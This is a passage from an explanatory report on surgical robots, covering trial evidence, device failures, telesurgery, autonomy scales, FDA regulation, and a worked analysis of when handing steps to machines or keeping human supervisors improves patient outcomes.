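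The ROLARR trial (2017) used this measure. Its investigators randomly assigned 471 patients at 29 sites in 10 countries to robotic or keyhole surgery. According to *Robot-assisted radical surgery for colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, surgeons converted 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the keyhole ones. The difference was not statistically significant. The odds ratio was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.21), so the robot might have cut the odds of conversion by about two-thirds or raised them by about a fifth. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* reports that the robotic operations took longer, cost about $1,100 more per patient, and led to no better bladder or sexual function after six months.

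The iROC trial (2022) compared robotic and open surgery for removing the bladder in 338 people with bladder cancer at nine UK hospitals. Over the first 90 days, patients in the robotic group spent a median of 82 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 80 in the open group. They also had fewer blood clots and wound complications, while deaths and recurrences of cancer were similar. However, the robotic operations used smaller cuts than the open ones, so keyhole surgery without a robot might have produced the same benefit. The trial had no such group for comparison.

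REAL, a larger trial at 11 Chinese hospitals, avoided this problem by comparing robotic with keyhole surgery, again for rectal cancer. The investigators randomised 1,240 patients and analysed 1,171. In the table, the tumour-margin result comes from *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer*, and the three-year results, published in 2025, come from *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*.

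| Outcome in REAL | Robotic | Keyhole |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour within 1 mm of the edge of the removed tissue | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Cancer returned in or near the pelvis within three years | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Alive and free of cancer after three years | 87.2% | 83.4% |
| Alive after three years | 94.7% | 93.0% |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in overall survival was not. Robotic surgery prevented about one recurrence for every 42 patients. Patients in the robotic group also had better urinary function over the first year and better sexual function. The evidence on recurrence is fairly strong, because it was the outcome the investigators designed the trial to measure and the pathologists who examined the tissue did not know which operation each patient had had.

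The results probably differ from ROLARR's partly because surgeons in REAL had to have completed their learning curve before enrolling patients, whereas those in ROLARR had varying experience with robots. Trial size may also matter, since ROLARR was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. It is less clear how well REAL's results apply to less experienced hospitals. COLRAR, a Korean trial that stopped early after randomising 295 patients, found no significant improvement in the quality of the removed tissue. *Resection quality and oncologic outcomes after robotic versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision*, a 2026 meta-analysis, covers four trials with 1,952 patients, but well over half of those patients were in REAL, so it adds less independent evidence than the total suggests.

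We also cannot assume that a robot that helps with one operation will help with others. The FDA first warned about robotic devices in cancer surgery in 2019, and it has cited a limited report of possibly lower long-term survival after robotic hysterectomy for cervical cancer.

In all of these trials, surgeons made the decisions in both groups, so the trials compare the tools surgeons used. REAL shows that a better tool can help an experienced surgeon. The trials provide no evidence of how well the robot would do without a surgeon, because no group had an operation without one. To test that, researchers would have to compare a robot under a surgeon's control with a robot that chose its own movements.

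### Device failures and injuries

The largest set of data on failures comes from reports to the FDA. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh et al., 2016) analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. From 2007 onwards, there were about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 operations.

These figures are old, and they do not measure the true rate of harm from the robots, because hospitals do not report every failure and a report of a death does not establish that the robot caused it. The types of malfunction are more informative. In about 15% of the reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and in about 9% an instrument moved in a way the surgeon had not intended. Unintended movement threatens human control more directly than broken instruments do.

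Trials follow every patient, so they give a clearer rate, though for far fewer operations. The most recent figures come from *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which recorded one malfunction in 63 patients, when equipment in the operating theatre crushed a connecting cable. The patient was not yet under anaesthetic and had the operation three days later with a new cable. One event is too few to estimate a rate, and a fault before anaesthesia is much less dangerous than one during a cut.

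### Operating from another city

A surgeon who can operate from a console across the room can in principle operate from much further away. Surgeons in New York first did this in 2001, when they removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Such telesurgery then progressed slowly for about twenty years because of poor networks and the limits of the robots. As recently as January 2025, *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* found no randomised trials, only small groups of patients at specialist centres.

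Wang and colleagues ran the first trial, at five Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned 72 patients who needed surgery for prostate cancer or a kidney tumour to a surgeon in the same hospital or one 1,000 to 2,800 km away. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations. Nine patients withdrew, mostly to have surgery with a da Vinci robot instead of the Chinese one used in the trial. The surgeons completed all 32 remaining remote operations without handing over to anyone on site. Of the 31 local operations, 30 counted as successes, and the other was the one with the crushed cable.

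These results support the claim that telesurgery is feasible, but they do not yet show that it is as safe as local surgery. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a success rate up to ten percentage points lower than that of local surgery. Even with no failures in 32 operations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%. The surgical teams also judged their own success, although they used criteria set beforehand. Some of the authors work for the robot's manufacturer.

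#### Signal delay

A remote surgeon sees the tissue as it was a moment ago, and the instruments respond a moment late. An instrument moving at two centimetres a second travels three millimetres in 150 ms, so a surgeon working with that delay has to slow down or risk overshooting.

Distance causes only part of the delay. Light travels about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre, so the round trip over the longest route in Wang and colleagues' trial, from Beijing to Urumqi, takes at least 28 ms. The measured network delay was 47.5 ms, which excludes the time machines need to process the video and move the arms. *Feasibility and Initial Outcomes of Telesurgery in Urology* lists 29 operations over a typical distance of only 187 km in which the total delay was about 176 ms. The comparison is rough because these operations used a 5G mobile network, while Wang and colleagues used dedicated lines.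 Still, the network delay alone can make a system seem much more responsive than it is.

Over very long distances, the speed of light limits how quickly the robot can respond to the surgeon. ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026) mentions nearly a dozen operations between Orlando and Luanda, Angola, which are more than 7,000 miles apart. Optical fibre of that length adds at least 110 ms to the signal's round trip, however good the equipment.

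#### Lost connections and the surgeon at the bedside

A lost connection is more serious than a slow one, because the remote surgeon loses control altogether. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues, 2026) describes five operations that surgeons in São Paulo carried out in 2026 between two hospitals about 5 km apart. Near the end of the first, a prostate removal, a cable came loose at the patient's hospital and the console could no longer control the robot. A surgeon at the bedside took over and finished the last ten minutes or so without complications.

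Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in *Feasibility and safety of remote robotic hepatectomy*. In one of six liver operations performed over 1,200 km, a disconnected network cable interrupted surgery for about three minutes. The team had a spare console beside the patient but did not need it. Including Wang and colleagues' trial, in which a cable was crushed, three studies had a technical failure caused by a cable. Teams planning telesurgery need to check the cable connections in the operating theatre as well as the long-distance network.

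Teams differ on when the bedside surgeon should take over. Artifon and colleagues left the remote surgeon to judge whether the delay or picture had become unacceptable. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program*, on chest operations between the same two hospitals, instead set a delay limit of 200 ms, in line with Brazilian medical rules. A fixed limit is easier to apply under pressure, but a delay that is tolerable during one step may be dangerous during another. The delay never reached the limit in the chest operations, so the rule remains untested. Under either approach, the bedside surgeon has to be able to act without the remote surgeon's permission once the link has failed.

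A remote surgeon keeps the authority to make decisions but has less secure control of the robot. If the connection fails, the bedside surgeon takes over, so decisions pass to another person rather than to the machine. Patients have reason to know this before they consent. Artifon and colleagues' consent form described the distance between patient and surgeon, the network failures that could lead to a handover, and the right to choose conventional surgery.

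The safeguard also limits what telesurgery can do for places without surgeons. Artifon and colleagues consider it an absolute requirement to have a surgeon at the bedside who can finish the operation alone. In October 2026 Vipul Patel removed the prostate of a patient in another Florida hospital 35 miles away. It was the first telesurgery between two US hospitals, and ABC News notes that a qualified surgeon was in the room with the patient. With this requirement, telesurgery can bring a specialist to a hospital that already has a competent surgeon, but each operation needs two surgeons.

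### The humanoid robots and the missing doctors

In July 2026 *Nature* published *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja et al., 2026), in which surgeons at the University of California San Diego removed the gallbladders of two live pigs by controlling a humanoid robot. The study tested whether a Unitree G1, a fairly cheap general-purpose robot, could use hand-held surgical instruments in an ordinary operating theatre, without the large, specialised arms of a da Vinci surgical robot.

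Surgeons drove the robots' every movement from a nearby console, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*. Surgeons also placed the ports, and a senior surgeon or an experienced trainee assisted at the bedside. Some coverage wrongly suggested that the robots had worked alone. The New York Sun's article, Curl (2026), has an incorrect headline, *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough*, and a subheading that contradicts it by explaining that skilled surgeons controlled the robots remotely.

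The accounts also differ on the second robot. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes one operation by a robot with a human assistant and another by two robots side by side. The paper reports that a second robot held the camera and tissue only briefly, during the first operation, and that a human gave most of the bedside help in both. The paper's account is more detailed and should take precedence, though the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026) repeats the university's version.

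A single senior surgeon operated the console for both pigs, viewing the tissue through a headset and moving two handles and a pedal, much as with a da Vinci. The important technical difference was that a da Vinci arm mechanically holds in place the point where the instrument pivots at the port. The humanoid had to locate each port with the camera in its head and calculate how to move its wrist so that the instrument always turned around that point. The pigs' breathing and the robot's slight drift kept shifting the ports, so the team repeatedly had to stop and recalibrate.

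In this system, software took over a task that the da Vinci's mechanical structure performs, but surgeons still made the surgical decisions. The critical decision in removing a gallbladder is which structures to cut. Mistaking the main bile duct for the gallbladder's own duct can cause lasting harm, so the surgeon clears away tissue until only the duct and the artery can be seen entering the gallbladder. In the pig operations, surgeons made this judgement and then clipped the duct by hand, because the robot had no suitable tool. They also decided when to pause, and had set conditions beforehand for abandoning the robot, such as instability in the animal's circulation.

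The surgeon gave up some quality of control. The robot followed the surgeon's hand with a delay of about 156 ms, even though the two were close together. In bench tests, its instrument strayed about 1.3 mm from a straight line and about 10 mm from a circle. Liang and colleagues also asked 13 surgeons to move pegs across a board, a standard training exercise. The surgeons took an average of 118 seconds with a da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 with hand-held instruments. Times varied greatly between surgeons, but the da Vinci was also clearly more accurate than the humanoid. These results are hard to reconcile with a senior author's claim, in the university's account, that surgery through the humanoid is just as precise as with an existing surgical robot.

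The pig operations went reasonably well for a first attempt. The surgeon actively controlled the robot for 56 minutes in the first operation and 32 in the second, excluding interruptions. The team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. The second operation also involved a minor bile spill and some bleeding from the liver. Four members of the surgical team rated the system's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average. The trial included only two pigs and one console surgeon, which is too few to establish that the method is safe.

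The researchers hope to use such robots in remote communities and on battlefields, and eventually to develop an autonomous assistant. An autonomous assistant might mean that the surgeon gave up some decisions. Moving the console to another room or city would not, as long as the surgeon still chose each movement and someone at the bedside could take over if the connection failed.

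## Surgical robots that plan and act under supervision

A few hospital robots already cut tissue without copying a surgeon's hand movements. In some knee and hip replacements, for example, a robot mills the bone to fit the implant while the surgeon watches. Engineers and doctors rate such robots on a scale of surgical autonomy, but they disagree about where even familiar ones belong on it.

### The six levels

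In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed a scale from level 0 to level 5. The table adds an example for each level where one exists.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows commands, perhaps scaling the movements | Controls every movement | The da Vinci |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restricts the tool | Controls the tool continuously | Mako, whose arm keeps a saw within the planned area of bone |
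| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a specific task | Specifies and starts the task, then monitors it | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a map the surgeon has completed |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Works out a plan and carries it out | Selects or approves the plan | TSolution One, which plans and mills bone for joint replacements |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions | Supervises, as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee | Disputed |
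| 5, full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Nothing | None |

The surgeon gives up continuous control at level 2. In Yang and colleagues' example, the surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews it while the surgeon watches and intervenes if necessary. At level 3 the robot also contributes to the plan. A level 4 robot could presumably change the plan during the operation, for instance if a tumour turned out to be larger than it looked on the scan.

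Other writers use the same numbers slightly differently, so readers need to check which version of the scale an author is using. Audrey Lee and colleagues, in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), start at level 1 and put the da Vinci there. They also assign separate levels to choosing among several plans and approving a single plan, which Yang and colleagues put at the same level.

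The levels measure autonomy, not danger. A robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants is at level 3, well above the da Vinci, but a slip with a da Vinci near a major artery is far more serious than a damaged follicle. Lee and colleagues accept that risk depends on the procedure and suggest that future versions of the scale account for this.

### Robots cleared in the United States

The most detailed count, now a few years old, is by Lee and colleagues, who screened 37,981 records in the FDA's databases and found 49 surgical robots with clearances from 2015 to 2023. They put 42 at autonomy level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The level 3 robots were TSolution One, the hair-transplant robot ARTAS iX, and Mona Lisa 2.0, which proposes where to take samples from a prostate and positions the needle guide.

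Lee and colleagues' figures give little support to the trend they see towards greater autonomy. Only four of the 34 robots that were new since 2015 were above level 1, a smaller share than the three of 15 among older robots, although the older group includes only robots that obtained a further clearance after 2015. No new level 3 robot appeared between 2016 and 2023.

Only 19 of the 49 robots had accompanying clinical data. These included all three robots at level 3 and three of the four at level 2, but only 13 of the 42 at level 1. Clinical data were missing mostly because of how the robots reached the market. For 44 of them, the manufacturer had to show that the robot was substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which it could often do without testing the robot on patients. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which small changes from one device to the next add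 up to a very different machine. This would be a particular problem if manufacturers added autonomy in small steps.

The newest total is more than 50 robotic systems with FDA marketing authorisation, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, a December 2026 report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The report doesn't break this total down by level of autonomy, and the FDA may count robots differently from Lee and colleagues, so we cannot use it to tell whether autonomous robots have become more common.

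### Approving a plan in advance

Andrew Gumbs and colleagues rate some of the same machines much higher. In *Surgery 4.0*, they put bone-milling robots at level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the cornea to correct eyesight. In their view, pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which correct abnormal heart rhythms, operate at level 5 "in all but name".

Both groups agree on what happens in bone milling. The surgeon approves a plan based on a scan and matches the scan to the patient's bone, a step called registration. The robot then removes the bone under supervision. Lee and colleagues rate the robot by its part in the planning, while Gumbs and colleagues emphasise that a machine, not a hand, alters the tissue.

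The second criterion measures automation more than autonomy. Yang and colleagues define a level 4 robot as one that makes medical decisions, but a robot that mills bone to an approved plan makes hardly any. Laser eye surgery seems to belong even lower, at level 2, because the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser follows them. Still, Gumbs and colleagues are right that surgeons and patients have long accepted machines that cut without a hand guiding them.

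Approving a plan can give the surgeon a lot of control over the milling if the plan settles everything important. A milling plan does this well because it fixes the shape and position of the cavity and leaves the robot little to choose. But approval is only a formality if the surgeon isn't able to judge the plan.

The patient's body must also still match the plan when the robot acts. Bone usually does because it is rigid. But if the registration is wrong, the robot will mill the right shape in the wrong place, so the surgeon has to check both the registration and the plan.

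Finally, the surgeon must be able to stop the robot before an error causes serious harm, which is easier with some machines than with others. A laser for eye surgery can fire 500 pulses a second, so if the surgeon takes a quarter of a second to react, about 125 more pulses reach the eye. Nobody can supervise each pulse, but stopping is still worthwhile because each one removes only a very thin layer.

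Advance approval works less well for soft tissue. Bowel moves as the patient breathes and stretches when an instrument pulls it. A robot that kept to a fixed plan would soon misplace stitches, but one that adjusted the plan would make choices the surgeon had not approved.

#### Defibrillators

Like an airbag, a defibrillator has to act without approval. When the heart goes into ventricular fibrillation, it stops pumping and the patient loses consciousness within seconds, so the device detects the abnormal rhythm and delivers a shock without a clinician's involvement.

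Doctors still have considerable control over the device, because they choose its settings in advance. In the MADIT-RIT trial of 1,500 patients (2012), doctors set some defibrillators to treat only heart rates of at least 200 beats a minute, instead of the conventional 170. Patients with the higher setting received far fewer unnecessary treatments and were about half as likely to die during the trial.

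The surgical scale has no good place for a defibrillator, which operates without supervision but does one narrow job. Yang and colleagues describe level 5 as a robotic surgeon, perhaps one capable of every procedure a general surgeon performs. It would be clearer to report separately how much supervision a machine has and how wide a range of decisions it makes.

### Programmed and learned robots

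Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that the autonomy in their surgical examples is programmed rather than learned. Engineers write the rules a programmed robot uses to turn a plan and sensor readings into movements. They can therefore work out the path of a milling tool before the robot touches the patient, and look for the faulty rule if the robot goes wrong.

A learned robot uses a trained model instead of such rules. Engineers usually record people operating the robot and train the model to predict the person's next movement from the camera images, a method called imitation learning. The training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the model until its predictions are close to what the people did. The model can then produce its own movements in an operation that was not in its training data.

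A learned model is useful in surgery because no engineer could list every way a gallbladder might look or move. But nobody can tell from the model's numbers what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. Engineers have to infer this from tests, which may leave out the unusual patient for whom the robot fails.

Whether a robot follows a program or a learned model also affects what the surgeon approves. The surgeon approves the cut itself when using a programmed milling robot, but may approve only a goal, such as clipping a duct, when using a robot controlled by a learned model, which chooses the movements as it goes along. The surgeon's control then depends much more on watching the robot and stopping it in time.

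### Stitching bowel and removing gallbladders

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from Johns Hopkins University, is the best-known attempt to automate surgery on soft tissue. In 2022 Hamed Saeidi, Axel Krieger and colleagues reported that it had joined two ends of bowel in live pigs through keyhole surgery. The task is demanding because one bad stitch can let bowel contents leak into the abdomen.

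STAR is mostly a programmed system, and it shared the work with people as follows:

1. Surgeons exposed the bowel and marked it with a fluorescent dye.
2. A camera measured the tissue in three dimensions, and software generated several plans for the stitches.
3. The operator chose a plan.
4. The robot tracked the pig's breathing and placed the stitches.
5. If the tissue moved too far from the plan, the software suggested a new plan to the operator.

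STAR operated on four pigs, which the researchers then observed for a week. In tests on artificial bowel, its stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons using either keyhole instruments or a surgeon-controlled robot. In *ArthroCut*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count the work among the landmarks of surgical autonomy, partly because the robot could recover from disturbances. STAR was at about level 3 because the operator chose among plans that the software had generated. The operator also sometimes had to correct the position of the needle, so the robot was not fully independent. Four pigs are too few to show how often such a join would leak.

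SRT-H, which Ji Woong Kim, Krieger and colleagues described in 2025, is a learned system that runs on da Vinci hardware. It carries out one phase of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and the artery. The researchers divided this phase into 17 steps, such as gripping the gallbladder, placing each of six clips and making the two cuts.

The system consists of two models. The upper model uses the camera images to generate an instruction in ordinary English, for example to place the second clip on the duct. The lower model turns the instruction and the images into movements. If the instrument drifts off target, the upper model can generate a correction, for example to move the right arm to the left. The researchers trained the models on about 17 hours of demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders.

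The researchers then tested SRT-H on eight other gallbladders, all outside the body. It completed all 17 steps every time, in a little over five minutes on average, and corrected itself about six times per gallbladder. An expert surgeon was faster. People changed the robot's instruments and loaded its clips during the tests, but did not control any of its movements.

The result is impressive, especially because the robot recovered from its own mistakes, but eight successes in eight attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing. People had prepared them beforehand, so the robot did not have to make the critical decision of which structures to cut.

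The English instructions could help a supervisor by showing what the robot is about to attempt. A surgeon who read that the robot was about to clip the wrong structure could stop it. But the lower model can still carry out a correct instruction badly, and the surgeon would have to notice that from the robot's movements.

### Results from 2026

Lu and colleagues applied machine learning to bone surgery, where programmed robots already work well. They argue that commercial knee surgery robots mostly carry out plans made in advance and cannot adapt much when conditions change. They trained a model, ArthroCut, on recordings of 21 knee replacements, including scans, video and the positions of the bones and the robot. The model issues commands to move, align and cut.

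ArthroCut also has fixed rules that block invalid commands, so it cannot cut before it has aligned the tool. Like Shneiderman's interlocks, these rules let engineers guarantee some limits on the robot's behaviour without knowing exactly what the learned model will do. The rules cannot guarantee a good cut, however. In seven trials on an artificial knee, the average success rate across the six standard cuts was 86%. A 14% failure rate is much too high for a patient, especially as surgeons already have robots that mill bone reliably.

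A shortage of data is another obstacle. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that regulations and manufacturers restrict access to records of how robots move during real operations. Researchers can record these movements in a laboratory, usually on artificial tissue, but a robot trained on these recordings may fail when the tissue looks different.

Chen and colleagues added videos of real surgery to their laboratory recordings and estimated the instruments' movements from the footage. On recordings with known positions, the estimates were off by about 6 mm for one instrument and nearly 10 mm for another. They gave the videos half the weight of the laboratory data in training. Despite these errors, the videos substantially improved the robot's performance at picking up needles and cutting on animal tissue outside the body. One test used chicken breast with fake blood.

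#### Surgical copilots

Some researchers aim for a robot that handles small parts of an operation on request. Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, call this a copilot and place it at levels 2 to 3. They divide the work by the four functions in the IEC's guidance:

| Function | Copilot | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Generating options | Works out possible movements from the surgeon's instruction and the images | States the aim |
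| Selecting | Makes small choices within limits approved beforehand | Chooses the task |
| Executing | Carries out short, limited movements | Can override it at any time |
| Monitoring | Tracks the tissue, the tools and its own uncertainty | Supervises |

For example, a surgeon might ask for the forceps to pull back a flap of tissue, and the copilot would decide which way to pull. Wang, Bai and Ren say copilots cannot yet run a whole operation continuously. They also treat response times of under a second as a goal for future work, which is a serious limitation for a machine they hope will help stop bleeding.

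The surgeon is meant to keep responsibility for decisions about the task, but the small choices left to the copilot can matter too. For example, the direction in which the forceps pull can expose a blood vessel to the knife or move it out of the way. How much the surgeon decides therefore depends on how widely the copilot's limits are set.

#### What has reached patients

Programmed robots have milled patients' bones and reshaped their corneas for years. Learned software has also reached operating theatres, though mostly in more modest roles. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026) gives the example of Maestro, a robot that recognises the surgeon's instruments and moves the camera to keep a chosen one centred. The software therefore influences what the surgeon can see, though the surgeon still does the cutting.

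The hair-transplant robot ARTAS iX may go further. According to Lee and colleagues, its manufacturer advertises machine learning that tracks each follicle, although the summary the company submitted to the FDA does not mention this. SRT-H, SurgVIL and ArthroCut are at a much earlier stage, because their tests used animal organs, animal tissue or artificial body parts.

Surgical robots may become more autonomous. A US government research agency will spend up to $175.3 million over five years on developing such robots, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, a blog post by the insurer Medmarc. The projects include robots that would treat strokes from inside the blood vessels.

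### The FDA and autonomy

Since 2015 the FDA has held that every surgical robot it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control, and so has no autonomy. That description fits the da Vinci but is hard to reconcile with robots that mill bone. FDA's *Product Classification* has a category for orthopaedic systems that plan surgical movements and carry them out "under user supervision". A surgeon who watches such a robot and can stop it has some control, but does not continuously control the instrument.

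By August 2026, FDA officials were openly discussing autonomy. Agler, a deputy office director there, defined autonomous medical devices as those that can perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention. Her examples included insulin pumps, heart implants and surgical robots with autonomous assistance.

She expects such devices may work more consistently than people, reduce errors caused by fatigue, and bring specialised care to remote places and military bases. The risks she lists include a machine carrying out an error before anyone can interrupt it, or failing to adapt to unusual anatomy. She also warns that clinicians may defer to a machine that is wrong, or lose track of the patient's condition because they have less to do.

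Agler mostly proposes tests, including animal studies, clinical studies and tests of how people use the device. She also warns manufacturers that adding autonomy to a moderate-risk device may lead the FDA to require the stricter approval it uses for high-risk ones. The manufacturer would then have to show that the device is safe and effective, not just that it resembles an existing one. This would help prevent predicate creep, but it would also cost more. Yang and colleagues cite an older industry survey in which companies spent an average of about $94 million to bring a device to market by the stricter route and $31 million by the ordinary one.

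In September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of surgical robots should submit. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page document covering signal delay, control of the instruments, cybersecurity, clinical data and training. According to Medmarc, the guidance applies to teleoperated systems under the "direct control or supervision" of a qualified practitioner and excludes autonomous robots, although some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. A bone-milling robot is hard to classify under these terms because it works under supervision but nobody teleoperates it.

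The FDA deferred the subject of autonomous robots to a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. The FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop's purpose as learning from the experience of manufacturers, healthcare providers, patients and others to help evaluate benefits and risks. Medmarc reports that the planned topics included terminology and future policy, so the agency was still consulting on basic terms more than a decade after it cleared TSolution One.

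### Whether a robot can practise medicine

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices but generally not how doctors treat patients. State boards license doctors, and hospitals and professional bodies set further requirements. This division works well when the device is a tool and a doctor makes the decisions. Yang and colleagues argue that it breaks down at level 5, and possibly at level 4, because the robot is then practising medicine as well as being a device. They suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design as safe while the medical profession licensed the robot as it licenses surgeons.

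A device that acts without a doctor's approval is not necessarily practising medicine. A defibrillator in effect diagnoses a dangerous heart rhythm and treats it, but regulating it as a high-risk device works well because its job is narrow enough to test thoroughly. A robot that decided during an operation whether to remove an organ would face a far wider range of situations, and no set of tests could cover them all. We license surgeons partly because examiners cannot test them on every future patient, so they look for general competence and require years of supervised practice.

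The FDA has begun to consider something similar for generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other output. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* describes an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 that proposes testing the competence of such devices, with reference to medical training, licensing examinations and periodic re-evaluation. The FDA would evaluate the finished device as people would use it, not only the underlying model. This matters for a system like ArthroCut, which combines a general-purpose model with surgical data and safety rules.

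The same discussion paper rates risk by how autonomous a system is, from giving information to acting fully autonomously, and by how serious the consequences could be. This improves on the surgical autonomy levels because it would separate a hair-transplant robot from one that operates near a major artery, even if both were equally autonomous.

Licensing would have to work differently for robots than for people, however, because a manufacturer can replace a robot's software after it passes an examination. SAGES, a US society of surgeons, notes that regulators designed the existing device classes for products with fixed functions. Gumbs and colleagues make a similar complaint about European rules and want systems to be monitored continuously and suspended automatically if they cross set thresholds. A software fault could also harm more patients than one surgeon's bad habit, because it could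 affect every hospital that had installed the same version.

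## The case for handing over decisions when machines perform better

Suppose that a surgical robot became better than surgeons at clipping and cutting a duct. A surgeon who insisted on making each decision would then cause some patients avoidable harm. The argument for letting the robot decide has three premises:

1. The machine does the step better than a person.
2. Putting a person in charge of the machine does not improve the result.
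3. Whoever produces the best result should decide.

If all three claims are true, the decision should pass to the machine. Whether to choose who decides on results alone is a moral question, and some people think that rights, dignity or responsibility can outweigh results. Experiments can test the other two claims, about performance and supervision.

The argument applies to one step at a time. A hospital could accept it for clipping a duct and reject it for the choice of whether to operate, which depends on what the patient wants. The machine should also be compared with the person who would actually do the work, who may be tired, inexperienced or absent. Agler, the FDA official, gives the example of self-adjusting ventilators, which could let staff care for more patients in a pandemic. Such a ventilator might be worth having even if an attentive specialist would do slightly better, because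 there would not be enough specialists.

### Standard steps and rare cases

To show that a machine is better at a standard step, such as stitching healthy bowel, researchers need to compare it with competent surgeons on many similar patients, preferably assigned at random. If a machine completes $n$ independent steps without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. It would take about 3,000 successes in a row to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 steps. SRT-H, the learned system that clipped and cut ducts in pig gallbladders, has succeeded eight times in a row. Dozens of stitches in one operation are not independent tests, because one patient's fragile tissue could make them all fail.

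Rare cases need different evidence, because a trial may include only a few of them. If one patient in 500 has an unusual arrangement of ducts, a trial of 3,000 patients would include about six such patients. Even if the machine succeeded with all six, its failure rate in such cases could be as high as 39%. Researchers would have to seek out or create rare cases by collecting recordings from many hospitals, building artificial organs that copy known variations, and introducing problems such as sudden bleeding or a dirty lens. They would also have to keep monitoring the machine in use, because they can't design tests for complications they haven't foreseen.

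A good average can hide poor performance on rare cases. This table uses invented numbers for 100,000 operations, 200 of which are unusual.

| | Failures in ordinary cases | Failures in unusual cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine does all | 100 (0.1%) | 40 (20%) | 140 |
| Surgeon does all | 299 (0.3%) | 10 (5%) | 309 |
| Machine does ordinary cases, surgeon does unusual ones | 100 | 10 | 110 |

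The machine is better overall, although it is four times worse than the surgeon in unusual cases. If a scan can identify these patients beforehand, it is best to send them to the surgeon and leave the rest to the machine. Otherwise, if all failures are equally serious, it is still better to let the machine handle every case. So a weakness in rare cases does not by itself defeat the argument for handing over the decision, which depends on whether someone can recognise those cases in time.

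For most surgical steps, researchers do not yet have either kind of evidence. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 experiments with robots that assist a surgeon autonomously. Researchers ran 62% of them on artificial body parts, 19% in simulation and 19% on tissue outside the body, so none involved a living patient. About 70% focused on moving the camera, where a mistake is less dangerous than it is in cutting. The case that machines perform better is much stronger for narrow, programmed tasks, such as those a defibrillator performs.

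### When supervision helps

Even a machine that outperforms people makes some errors. A supervisor may catch a few of them without improving the overall result, because supervisors also make mistakes, including stopping the machine when it was right.

Let $e$ be the share of steps that the machine gets wrong and $H$ the harm from each error. Without a supervisor, the average harm per step is $eH$. A supervisor who catches a share $c$ of the errors reduces this to $e(1-c)H$. However, the supervisor also wrongly overrides a share $f$ of the correct steps, and each of these mistakes does harm $h$. The average harm with a supervisor is

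$$e(1-c)H + (1-e)fh$$

Supervision helps if this is less than $eH$, which simplifies to

$$e\,c\,H > (1-e)\,f\,h$$

The left side is the harm the supervisor prevents, and the right side is the harm the supervisor causes. The next table gives both per 1,000 steps for a supervisor who catches half the errors ($c = 0.5$) and wrongly overrides 1% of correct steps ($f = 0.01$), assuming a wrong override does a tenth as much harm as a machine error ($h = 0.1H$). These numbers are hypothetical.

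| Machine's error rate | Errors caught | Harm prevented | Correct steps overridden | Harm caused | Effect of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 10H | 9.8 | 0.98H | Prevents 9.02H |
| 0.2% | 1 | 1H | 9.98 | 0.998H | Almost none |
| 0.05% | 0.25 | 0.25H | 9.995 | 1.00H | Adds 0.75H |

The same supervisor is very useful with the least reliable machine but harmful with the most reliable one. As the machine improves, the supervisor has fewer errors to catch but can still spoil just as many correct steps.

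The break-even point depends heavily on how the two kinds of harm compare. If a machine error can kill and a wrong override only wastes a minute, $h$ might be a thousandth of $H$. Supervision would then be worthwhile until the machine made only about one error in 50,000 steps. But interrupting a robot while it closes a bleeding artery could be as dangerous as an error by the robot.

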